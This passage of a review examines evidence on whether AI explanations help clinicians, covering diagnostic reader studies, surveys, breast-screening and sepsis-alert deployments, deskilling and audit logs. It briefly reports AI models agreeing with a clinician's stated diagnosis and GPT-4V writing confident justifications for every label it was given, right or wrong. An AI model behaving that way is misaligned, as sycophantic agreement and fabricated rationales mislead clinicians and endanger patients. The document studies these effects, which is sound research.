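Xu and colleagues also randomly varied when people saw the advice. Some made a diagnosis before seeing it, while others saw it with the photograph. Everyone made two decisions about each photograph, and those who saw the advice at the start reconsidered their diagnosis with the advice hidden.

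The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Among lay people, seeing the AI's advice first raised the share who were deferential by an average of 8.4 points, which could be due to chance. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, for those who saw written explanations. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of explanation and order, with about 19 in each, so 19 points represents only three or four people. Columbia DBMI describes this deference as particularly strong, and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This precaution is sensible, but the experiment is only weak evidence for it.

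Other studies suggest that early advice can be at least as helpful as later advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of a version of GPT customised for working with clinicians, clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 9.9 points higher than those using conventional resources. Those who consulted it for a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher, and the difference between the two orders could be due to chance. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that specialists who used the AI while making a diagnosis did as well as those who consulted it afterwards, and sometimes better, though the group that consulted it afterwards had only five members.

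These results concern average performance, so they do not rule out that early advice makes wrong answers harder to reject.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that a conversational model's advice can change, sometimes for the worse, after a clinician shares a diagnosis. A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia" and gets agreement may not have received an independent opinion. When clinicians diagnose first, it would be safer to record the diagnosis where the model cannot access it. The record would also help an investigator establish later whether the advice changed the decision.

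### Citations that seem to support the answer

Some systems show doctors passages from medical texts instead of an argument written by the model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and gives the most relevant passages to a language model. The model then chooses an answer and lists the passages it used.

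Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and made a final choice. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Nobody saw CORA's answer without the passages, so the experiment cannot show how much the passages contributed. Some of the gain may also have come from reconsidering the question.

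The physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer. The table covers cases where either the physician's first answer or CORA's answer was right, but not both.

| | Passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

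When a passage seemed to support an answer, physicians followed 77% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, a gap of 12 percentage points. When no passage did, they followed 34% and 8%, a gap of 26 points. Apparent support therefore made physicians much more willing to change their minds, but worse at telling good advice from bad.

Considering the passages was still reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others. The passages were dangerous in the exceptions, when they discussed the right disease or drug without establishing that the answer was correct.

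The percentages for wrong advice are imprecise because they rest on 48 decisions. The direction of causation is also unclear, because physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these possibilities. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, only match its topic or contradict it, and with no passage.

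Physicians again erred more often by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They kept a wrong answer, or changed it to another wrong one, 61 times when CORA was right, and gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. By the published counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians would have scored higher by always following it.

The experiment probably encouraged more checking than ordinary use would, because physicians had to rate every passage and the program highlighted the relevant sentences. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI summaries clicked a link to check it. Physicians may be more careful than people searching the web, but they have little time to read sources in a busy clinic.

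### Why the results differ

An explanation helps a reader catch errors only if the reader can check it. A radiologist who reads that masses in the liver suggest metastatic cancer can look for them on the scan and judge how strong the evidence is. A lay person can see the border of a mole but may not know how irregular a border has to be before it matters. This helps explain why written explanations made lay people more vulnerable to wrong advice, while the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses no more often than those who saw short answers.

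Doctors with relevant expertise can still be misled by a passage that seems to support a wrong answer. The physicians who used CORA worked in dermatology, yet they gave up 15 of 23 right answers when they saw such a passage. To check one, a doctor has to notice what it leaves out, which is harder than confirming that it concerns the right disease.

The way a system produces its reasons may also matter. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V justified every label it was given, right or wrong. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 reached its own diagnosis by reasoning, and all its wrong diagnoses came with faulty reasoning, so a careful reader had at least a chance of spotting the fault. Some correct diagnoses also came with reasoning that contained errors readers could spot. For example, the argument for melanoma of the eye included a point headed "Pathological Confirmation", although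 the case description gave no pathology result.

Task difficulty also limits what an experiment can detect. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study got so few diagnoses right unaided that wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a task that was too easy. Its 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with the help of a conversational AI, choosing from three possible lung diseases. The researchers varied how often the AI was wrong and whether its reasons appeared as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text.

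The doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, and the format of the explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. Accuracy was so high that a better explanation could hardly have raised it. Every condition included an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations help at all.

Format did affect the doctors' mental effort, trust and speed. Decision trees required the least mental effort, and flowcharts took the longest. Doctors trusted highlighted text most and preferred it, although Chu and colleagues had predicted that they would trust it least. They did not diagnose better with it, however, and the radiologists likewise found all three kinds of advice about equally helpful despite the differences in their accuracy.

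The results for laypeople resemble those of the used-car experiment, where Mishra and colleagues found that written explanations improved decisions by making people follow the advice more, not by helping them override errors. An explanation that gives only reasons for an answer may have this effect, because it gives the reader no reason to disagree.

One alternative is to show clinicians evidence against the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's, the system could show similar cases or features that conflict with the prediction. Zewe describes a related proposal in which the AI points out other conditions to consider after the user gives a diagnosis. These designs need testing before hospitals adopt them, because the radiologists who saw a list of alternatives agreed with wrong advice more often than those who saw a single answer.

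## What clinicians say in surveys and interviews, and what reviews find

Surveys of clinicians' preferences can show what clinicians want to know before they use a system, and whether explanations matter more to them than evidence that the system is accurate. But preferences are not enough to determine which explanations work, since the general practitioners who preferred highlighted text diagnosed no better with it.

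### How much explanations matter to clinicians

Most clinicians say explanations are important when researchers ask them directly. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% of the 33 physicians surveyed agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of acute care, 79% of clinicians agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. The paper suggests on this basis that trust depends more on transparency than on assumed reliability. The two figures cannot show this, because a clinician could agree that understanding increases trust and still care far more about error rates.

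Such questions are also easy to agree with. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists items from earlier questionnaires, including "It is important for me to know how the model makes its recommendation". Few clinicians would disagree with that statement, which does not mention the time it takes to read an explanation.

For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trust, although they consistently wanted explanations too. They seem to regard validation as the main reason to trust a system and explanations as help in using it.

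Some of the information clinicians want is about the whole system rather than one patient. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes a 2019 study by Cai and colleagues in which pathologists wanted to know what data a prostate cancer tool was trained on and how conservative its decisions were. A short description of the tool could include this information, which a heatmap does not show.

Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing routine. Participants largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet the clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. An on-screen explanation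 would not provide that support, because a doctor would not learn from it whom to contact about a suspected fault or who will investigate it.

### Which explanations they prefer

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of explanation for a deep learning model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They emailed survey invitations to nurses and physicians at two American university health systems. Sixty-two people started the survey and 39 finished it, taking 48 minutes on average. The results may therefore overrepresent clinicians who were already interested in the subject.

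For each of five high-risk patients, participants listed the five measurements that best indicated the danger. They then saw the explanations in random order and could revise the list after each one:

- Attribution scores showed how much each measurement had raised or lowered the predicted risk.
- A counterfactual showed which measurements would have to change for the patient to leave the riskiest 5%.
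- A rule listed conditions, such as a heart rate above 92 and a respiratory rate above 20, that would probably keep the patient in that group whatever the other measurements were.

The table gives average agreement on a scale from −2 to 2, except in the last row.

| | Attribution scores | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the model" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
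| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| "Influenced which measurements I consider important" | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Changes to the list of five | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution scores ranked first on every measure, but by a small margin. When participants rated each type of explanation overall at the end, the differences in trust and understanding could have been due to chance. Participants may also have made more changes to the list with attribution scores because that display covered five to seven measurements, while the other explanations averaged about four, which gave them more material for revising a list of five. Because all the patients really did look high-risk, the study cannot show whether the explanations would have raised trust in a false alarm as much.

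Thirty of the 39 participants wanted to see only the few most important scores instead of all of them, and 18 wanted several types of explanation together. Wagner and Schlippe also found that physicians liked a combination. They rated a box around the abnormality with a written report best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability.

Preferences seem to differ for images. In the largest study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, the 118 non-experts preferred counterfactual images to LIME and another method that highlights regions. In a smaller study, five gastroenterologists preferred explanations in terms of clinical concepts to heatmaps. The contrast with Brown and colleagues' results fits Cinà and colleagues' earlier point that explanations are harder to interpret for images than for health records.

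Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, studied psychologists at a Danish online therapy clinic. The model uses patients' questionnaire answers to estimate the probability that each of four treatments (for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia) is suitable. The psychologists tried it on invented patients and described their thoughts as they went.

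The clinicians liked plots that showed how uncertain the model was, because they expected some cases to be ambiguous. They also liked seeing which answers counted for and against a prediction, because this resembled their own reasoning. They came to trust the model in steps, first working out what the display meant, then considering what could go wrong, and then deciding when they would rely on it. Even then, they would use it only for low-risk tasks such as screening before an interview, and only if it flagged any risk of suicide. Good explanations made them willing to try the model, but they still wanted evidence that it worked, including continuing data on its performance.

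Patients and doctors may want different kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a November 2026 study in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. Counterfactuals are appealing because they seem to show patients what they could change, but they describe the model's predictions, not the effect of treatment.

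### Differences between roles and tasks

Brown and colleagues found that physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' opinions did not change. They suggest that nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is unlikely to alter. However, how much the explanations raised trust did not differ significantly by role or age.

There is little evidence on how seniority affects clinicians' trust in AI. Cadena-Yanez and colleagues found that participants trusted AI more for administrative tasks than for clinical decisions, regardless of their clinical experience. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), clinicians in Bangladesh preferred combined explanations of a model for pregnancy risks, but the study included only 14 clinicians, all with less than five years' experience. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*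 (2025) used interviews with ten physicians to examine another possible influence, the fear of legal liability.

Clinicians' ratings of AI may also depend on the task. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* describes a 2026 survey in which 68 clinicians each assessed one of three scenarios. Explainability ratings averaged 3.92 for a triage scenario, compared with 4.47 and 4.54 for the other two. Trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly, but with about 23 clinicians per scenario, the survey could detect only large differences.

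### Stated views and behaviour

Half of the physicians in Wagner and Schlippe's study trusted false AI diagnoses, across all types of explanation tested. Valuing explanations evidently did not enable these physicians to use them to catch errors.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found a similar gap in the intensive care experiment mentioned earlier, where doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations influenced them. For example, a doctor who had already chosen the recommended dose might find an explanation reassuring and rate it highly without changing anything. Another might change the dose because of the recommended number alone and give the explanation a low rating.

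*Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites a study of sepsis treatment in which clinicians rated AI as more useful, and said it gave them more confidence, when it listed the features behind its recommendation. Nagendran and colleagues' result suggests that such ratings don't necessarily mean the explanations changed treatment.

Physicians may not look more closely at an explanation when they most need it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians examined a mannequin and reviewed data for six simulated patients with sepsis, then prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. According to Ud Din and colleagues, they paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. The advice itself can have a strong effect. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 simulation, physicians changed their prescription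 in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion.

A clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, would open an explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own impression. This saves time, but the clinician won't see the explanation when they and the AI make the same mistake. In the earlier example of 100 diagnoses, the AI made 20 mistakes and the doctor had independently made the same mistake in ten of those cases, so a doctor with this habit would not open the explanation for any of those ten.

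Clinicians can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. One study in Ud Din and colleagues' review tested 27 ophthalmologists on six types of output and found that they often overestimated their understanding. Clinicians may therefore rate an explanation as clear because the display looks simple, even when they have misunderstood it.

### Why counts of positive studies mislead

Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies of medical imaging up to November 2025 and counted how many reported good results. The table covers studies that measured each outcome directly.

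| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety, including automation bias | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for decisions could all have occurred without the explanations having any effect, if the studies compared explained AI with no AI rather than with unexplained AI. The review's examples of improvement include the neurosurgeons described earlier, whose gain came almost entirely from the AI's prediction alone. The 2026 editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends keeping the AI's predictions the same in both conditions, which would solve this problem.

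Most of the studies are also small, with a median of ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. If an explanation had no effect, each of ten clinicians would be equally likely to do slightly better or slightly worse with it, and at least seven would do better in about 17% of such studies. If researchers are more likely to publish these favorable results than the rest, then favorable results will make up an even larger share of published studies.

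The count for trust is also flawed because it includes any increase as a success, whether or not the AI deserved more trust. The rise in trust in the melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues would count as a success, even though trust was no lower when the system reported weak evidence. Some of the 33 assessments were not experiments; one was a survey in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high ratings.

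Safety is most relevant to whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice, but it has the fewest studies and the worst results. Both studies with positive results used unusual designs. One gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed 16 clinicians similar cases instead of marking the image afterwards. Ud Din and colleagues consider such designs promising because they make clinicians compare alternatives. This explanation is plausible, but 26 clinicians are too few to establish it.

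A larger review has the same difficulty. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found positive results in 121 of 140 studies (86%), but warned against reading this as an estimate of how well collaboration works. Fifty-four of the studies did not compare people working with and without AI. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied on self-reports.

Fifty-three studies considered explanations or displays of uncertainty. Strong and colleagues report benefits in 38 of them. In 22, they report that the format mattered, with some formats increasing mental effort or over-reliance. These counts add up to 60, so at least seven studies belong to both groups. This overlap would be expected if the same explanation can help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong.

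### When explanations do not raise trust

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten studies, found in a March 2023 search, in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*. Five studies reported that explanations raised trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that trust could go up or down depending on the explanation. Clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones could lower it.

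The share of positive results is 50% in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review and 73% in Ud Din and colleagues'. Rosenbacke and colleagues included models that use patient records as well as images, and ten studies are too few for a precise percentage, so the difference is not evidence that explanations have improved.

The five positive studies are also weak evidence of cause and effect. In the largest, which included 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found AI's results easier to understand were more inclined to trust it. But physicians who already liked AI might have answered both questions favourably. In another, about 70% of pathology professionals agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed, but these were also self-reports. A third did not clearly state how many clinicians took part.

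The two studies with varied results, both by Naiseh and colleagues, are more useful because they examined how clinicians used the explanations. In interviews about cancer treatment, some physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant, while others searched them for confirmation of what they already thought. In a later study of 41 practitioners, explanations made participants more inclined to accept chemotherapy recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

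## Evidence from systems in use and from trials

To learn how AI affects real patients, researchers need trials in ordinary care and records from hospitals that already use the systems, because reader studies and surveys cannot show this. Some systems seem to help patients, but hospitals usually give every clinician the same display, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of explanations.

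### Swedish breast screening

In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by Transpara, a commercial deep learning program. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10; one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

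The radiologists could see the score for every mammogram. If the score was 8 or more, they read the images first without marks and then with marks on the areas that Transpara had flagged as suspicious. Like the boxes on chest X-rays described earlier, the marks showed where to look but not why the area had been flagged. The table covers the first 39,996 women in the AI group, except for 306 whose mammograms Transpara could not score.

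| Risk score | Mammograms | Radiologists | Marks available | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) report the final results. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers.

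| | With AI | Ordinary screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The interval excludes a 20% increase, the largest the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

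The rise in sensitivity should be interpreted with care, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two random groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which makes unnecessary treatment less of a concern but does not rule it out.

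The benefit in MASAI could have come from the scores, the second reading of risky mammograms, the marks or all of these, and no group of radiologists had the scores without the marks. A later trial could randomly hide the marks on mammograms that score 8 or more. Mammograms with these scores made up less than a quarter of the total but contained 238 of the 244 cancers in the interim results.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, suggests that AI can help even when radiologists do not see its output. Radiologists read the mammograms without knowing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent a mammogram to a joint meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04).

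The radiologists in MASAI often overrode the program. It flagged the 1% of mammograms it rated riskiest, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women flagged, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. The interim results cannot show how many of the 301 decisions not to recall were right, because a missed cancer may take years to appear.

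Lång told Lund University that many Swedish regions have started using AI, and that doing so requires little more than connecting the software to existing IT systems. But all the MASAI readings took place at one centre, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists, one type of X-ray machine and one version of Transpara. Lång and colleagues write that clinics adopting AI need a system for monitoring its performance.

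### The Epic Sepsis Model

A warning system for sepsis shows what happens without such checks. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, released the system in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Its model was a weighted sum of facts about the patient, much simpler than a deep network, but the company owned the formula.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.63, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. About 7%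 of the stays involved sepsis. At these rates, the model would catch 23 cases, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms in 1,000 stays.

Epic had reported much better figures. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributes the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) mention another likely cause, which is that the model counted antibiotics as evidence of sepsis. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning based on the prescription comes too late to be much use. An explanation that listed antibiotics among the reasons for a warning might have exposed this fault, but only a comparison with patients' outcomes could show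 that the model was missing two cases in three.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version.

The new model is clearly better, but its performance still varies between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even at the right cut-off, staff would have to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria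 for it in their first hour, before the model had the blood count it needs for a reliable prediction.

By Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the first, four years after the critical study. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own reports. The continued use of the first version suggests that publishing an error is not enough if nobody at the hospital is responsible for acting on it.

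### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina gave people that job. Its sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, is a deep network that calculates every emergency patient's risk once an hour. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, who helped to build it, did not try to explain its scores. In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), they argue that experts disagree about what counts as sepsis and that its treatment follows the same protocol whatever the cause.

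An earlier alert system at Duke had gone badly. For some patients it produced more than 100 pop-up messages a day, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. For Sepsis Watch, the hospital instead divided the work between named groups:

- A nurse from the rapid response team watches a list of patients on a tablet and phones the doctor about each one at high risk.
- The emergency doctor decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis.
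- The developers maintain the model and keep its current scores on a large screen in their office.
- During the pilot, a committee of medical, nursing and IT leaders met every month to review problems and change procedures.
- An outside board oversees safety.

The phone call matters because only about one in five patients above the high-risk cut-off had sepsis. Before the launch, the developers tested the model on Duke's own patients and ran it for three months with only four expert users. They trained nurses individually and showed staff cases the model had got wrong as well as cases it had got right. A one-page sheet, modelled on drug labels, listed the model's accuracy and the situations in which it should not be used, such as intensive care. Beforehand, the team also discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets.

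Nurses soon began, on their own initiative, to read the patient's record before phoning so that they could answer the doctor's questions. The doctor therefore got reasons for concern from the nurse's reading of the record, not from the model. Sendak and colleagues conclude that model outputs don't have to be explainable but clinical decisions do, and that connecting the two takes a lot of work. A hospital that buys a similar model without paying for the nurses' time should not expect the same result.

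This account comes from the system's developers and may be biased in its favor, although an independently funded anthropologist carried out interviews and observations. The account is good evidence that clinicians will work with an unexplained model when the hospital supports them, but it cannot show that they would have done worse with explanations or that Sepsis Watch saved lives.

Studies of other sepsis systems provide some evidence about effects on patients. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that the in-hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced a deep learning alert. Because this study compared periods before and after the change, other improvements in care could have contributed. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes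 a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine learning alerts, compared with about 60% without them.

*Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a review of systems in use, found that some hospitals displayed only an alert, while others added information or recommendations. None reported which display led to better action, so the review does not isolate the effect of an explanation.

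### Logs of overrides and explanations

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians in live care to receive the same advice with or without an explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a September 2026 review, still recommended studies that compare the two and record when clinicians override the advice. Hospitals also do not seem to have published how often clinicians open explanations during routine work.

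The closest evidence comes from systems that hospitals use but researchers tested in separate sessions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a program that has recommended insulin doses, with explanations, at Zhongshan Hospital since December 2022. To measure the effect of the explanations, the researchers gave eight clinicians the records of 40 patients.

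*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, which shows a patient's changing risk, the main risk factors and a written recommendation. Sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians were more confident with it but no more accurate. Senior clinicians explored the underlying data more than junior ones. The same software could count such actions during real appointments, so technical limits probably don't explain the lack of published logs.

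Hospitals have some data on how clinicians respond to alerts. In the study of two emergency departments, nurses reported telling the doctor about their concern in about 55% of cases. We would need to know which patients had sepsis to tell whether the nurses ignored useful warnings or sensibly filtered out false ones.

Override logs can also help hospitals correct the software. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* used explanation methods to find patterns in the alerts that clinicians rejected. For example, clinicians tended to reject reminders about breast screening for patients in hospice care, so the suggested correction was to stop sending those reminders. These explanations go to the people who maintain the system, who have time to check them against many cases.

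### Whether clinicians stay able to check

A doctor must recognise bad advice to override it, and regular use of AI might weaken that skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

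If the whole drop reflects lost skill, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also have caused the drop. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, which would be just as bad for those patients but easier to reverse.

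Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a way to measure such changes. They would randomly vary when each clinician starts and stops using the AI. Researchers could then compare clinicians who have just lost access with others who never had it, which is the comparison missing from the Polish study. The same design separates the effect of AI on first use from the effect of getting used to it:

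total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Short experiments can overstate the lasting benefit of explanations. Suppose that an explained alert improves accuracy by 6 percentage points on the first day, but after a year clinicians have stopped reading the explanations and accuracy has fallen by 4 points. A short experiment would show a gain of 6 points, although only 2 remain after a year. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time.

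In the MASAI trial, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read mammograms from the AI group or the ordinary group, so the same people worked both with and without AI. In the ordinary group they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about the same as the screening programme had found before the trial. This offers some indirect reassurance that using AI did not cause a large loss of skill, perhaps because they still read without it about half the time. Clinics could likewise schedule some sessions without AI, which would provide practice and show whether performance was slipping. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could still grow if radiologists come to regard the AI as safe.

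### Testing, logs and audit

A heatmap concerns one decision, but the hospital also has to answer for how well the tool works across all its patients.

Testing can be simple. If the Australian clinics had first tried Moleanalyzer-Pro on 50 stored images of confirmed melanomas, they would have expected it to miss about nine at most, based on the lowest sensitivity from the earlier American and European studies, 81.6%. At the 63.2% sensitivity that researchers later measured in Australia, it would have missed about 18. Chance would rarely produce such a difference, so the clinics would have had a warning before any patient depended on the score.

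Once a tool is in use, a good log records the model's version, its advice, what the clinician saw, the final decision and the patient's eventual diagnosis. Auditors should review accepted recommendations as well as overrides. Suppose triage nurses change 100 of 1,000 recommended urgency levels. Reviewing those 100 shows whether the nurses were right to disagree, but any over-reliance would be among the other 900. If a random sample of 100 of these accepted recommendations contains five serious mistakes, there are probably about 45 among the 900.

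The eventual diagnosis is often the hardest information to obtain. The MASAI researchers could use a regional cancer registry, but a clinic may never hear again from a patient whose mole it did not remove. Alerts can also distort the record. Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that a sepsis alert may prompt doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Running a model at first with its scores hidden from the treating clinicians avoids this problem.

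Agyei cites the Epic Sepsis Model as one example of unclear responsibility, and proposes that hospitals and developers agree who does what at each stage, from design and purchase to monitoring and correction. The proposal also covers how to investigate incidents, tell patients about them and offer redress.

Such records help to separate the hospital's responsibility from the clinician's. If a model misses a melanoma after the hospital has logged similar misses for months, the hospital has to explain why it kept using the model. If the model had been performing as expected and the doctor accepted its score without examining the mole, the doctor bears more of the responsibility, even though the heatmap could look the same in both cases.

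## What regulators and the law require

A hospital can test and monitor a tool properly only if it knows how the developer built it, and several laws now require developers to disclose this. A few also require an explanation of individual results. The American rules concern what clinicians and hospitals can see, while European law also gives patients some rights. Liability law, which in Europe includes the Product Liability Directive, separately determines who pays when a patient is harmed.

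### What an American clinician must be able to review

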